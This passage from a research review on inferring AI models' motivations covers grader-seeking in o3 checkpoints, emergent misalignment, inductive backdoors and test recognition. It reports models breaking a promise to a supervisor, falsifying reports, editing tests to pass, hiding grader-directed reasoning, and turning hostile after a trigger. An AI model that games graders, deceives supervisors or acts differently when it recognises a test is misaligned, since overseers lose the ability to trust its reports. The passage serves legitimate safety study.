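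They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run trained the model's capabilities but included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They made 36 retrained copies of each version, one for each combination of three aspects of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

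On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions of the model favored the grader's preferences more strongly over those of each other party. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model was not just getting better at learning from documents or more willing to follow anyone's preferences. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain in others.

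#### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
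|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

An observer who assumed the late version was honest, or that it was dishonest, would have predicted one of the two results badly. An observer who assumed it wanted the grader's approval would have predicted both fairly well, provided they knew what it believed about the grader. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treated a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests that would fail if it kept its promise, and it broke the promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

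The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that training in cheating had affected this model less.

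The method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer, which would also follow the grader as long as the grader had power over it. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and the retraining may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, because models that could recall the documents when asked did not always use them in complex tasks. The rise across versions is stronger evidence than the gap for any one version. Every version read the same documents, so a bias in them can't explain the change.

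### Narrow training, broad changes

Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In a study that *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers, the newly trained model said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

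The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly hostile.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers on how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, which included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They were not asked to forecast the outcome, but their ratings suggest that the usual ideas about what models learn would not have led experts to expect it.

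*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes stranger cases. After training on outdated names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model learned 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and took on his persona. A third learned the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film, although it had been trained only on benevolent ones.

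Dubiński and colleagues warn in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well until something in the context triggers the bad behaviour. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

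### A utility function, a character or a set of habits?

An observer could explain all these findings in at least three ways. The first is that the model has a fixed utility function and pursues it everywhere. The second is that the model plays a character. A language model first learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people, and later training selects and refines one character, usually a helpful assistant, so the observer predicts what such a character would do. The third is that the model has habits that depend on the context, with no common goal behind them.

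| Finding | Fixed utility function | Learned character | Context-dependent habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices between outcomes | Expected | Possible, if the character has settled tastes | Not expected |
| No better writing for preferred causes | Not expected | Expected of a conscientious assistant | Possible |
| Hostile answers after training on secretly flawed code | Not expected | Expected, if the code suggests a malicious character | Not expected |
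| No such hostility when users asked for the flawed code | Doesn't explain the difference | Expected | Doesn't explain the difference |
| Bad behaviour only after a trigger | Not expected, unless the trigger changes the model's beliefs | Possible, if the trigger suggests another character | Expected |
| Late version of o3 follows the grader when its beliefs change | Expected, if it wants approval | Possible, if the character cares about grades | Not expected of a fixed response to the task |

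The character account best predicts the effects of narrow training. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is not. The character account also fits Zhou and Ackerman's results, since a conscientious assistant would write equally well for any decent cause and reluctantly for a harmful one. A fixed utility function best predicts the changes in o3's behaviour, because it specifies how a change in belief should alter the choice.

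These judgements were all made after the fact, and the character account is especially easy to fit to a known result. If a model had become more careful after training on flawed code, one could say it was playing a reformed programmer. As with a utility function, an observer can't predict anything from a character until they specify which one it is. The Hitler case would allow a fair test, because an observer could read the 90 facts before training and write down how a person with that biography would answer unrelated questions.

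No single account has to cover every case, because a character can have goals and which character a model plays can depend on the context. This is consistent with a model giving hostile answers in only 20% of cases, but an observer would need to estimate how often each character appears as well as what its goals are. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used 43,960 chat questions to rank what models value and found that the rankings sometimes predicted behaviour on new questions, but not consistently.

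### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may act on what it thinks the tester wants to see. Højmark and colleagues give examples from trials where they stated the conflicting preferences openly. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The first choice, at least, came from wanting to do well on the test, although both look like loyalty to users or developers.

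Bayes' rule shows how much test recognition weakens the evidence from clean results. Suppose a reward-seeking model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does, while a well-intentioned model never misbehaves. If the reward-seeker recognises no tests, 20 independent clean results multiply the odds of good intentions by 2²⁰, or about a million. If it recognises 90% of them, it passes each test with probability 0.95, and 20 clean results multiply the odds by only about 2.8. If it recognises every test, clean results don't change the odds.

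Reading the model's reasoning catches only some cases. Anthropic sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which nothing mentioned grading. In about 5% of them, it found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader without saying so. Højmark and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of through the prompt. They found no clear instance of a model doubting these beliefs, but they expect more capable models might notice the change and hide their preferences.

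### Reconstructing a model's priorities

In 2026, researchers proposed a science of model intentions to deal with these ambiguities. They distinguish what a model is trying to do in one conversation from its *motivational structure*, the lasting drives and priorities that produce such aims. Behaviour on ordinary questions can't show which structure a model has, so they want to combine it with evidence from the model's internal activity and from experiments where rival explanations predict different behaviour. The experiment with the two retrained copies of o3 is of this kind.

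Developers sometimes write a constitution, a document that sets out which values should take precedence in training. One concrete aim, called *inverse constitution learning*, is to work backwards from a trained model and reconstruct the priorities it actually follows. If a model is helpful until helping would cause harm, a useful reconstruction would predict how much harm it takes for the model to refuse, including for kinds of request that the researchers did not use to build the reconstruction.

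This differs from fitting one utility to each outcome, because the priorities may change with the context. It also allows for the possibility that short descriptions such as "wants approval" leave out too much. A model's flattery might come from a mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure of the answer, and no brief label would capture the proportions. A more detailed description could predict better, but it is also more likely to fit past behaviour by accident. Blandfort and Pawar's comparisons suggest that it should at least predict a model's behaviour better than the average behaviour of other models does.
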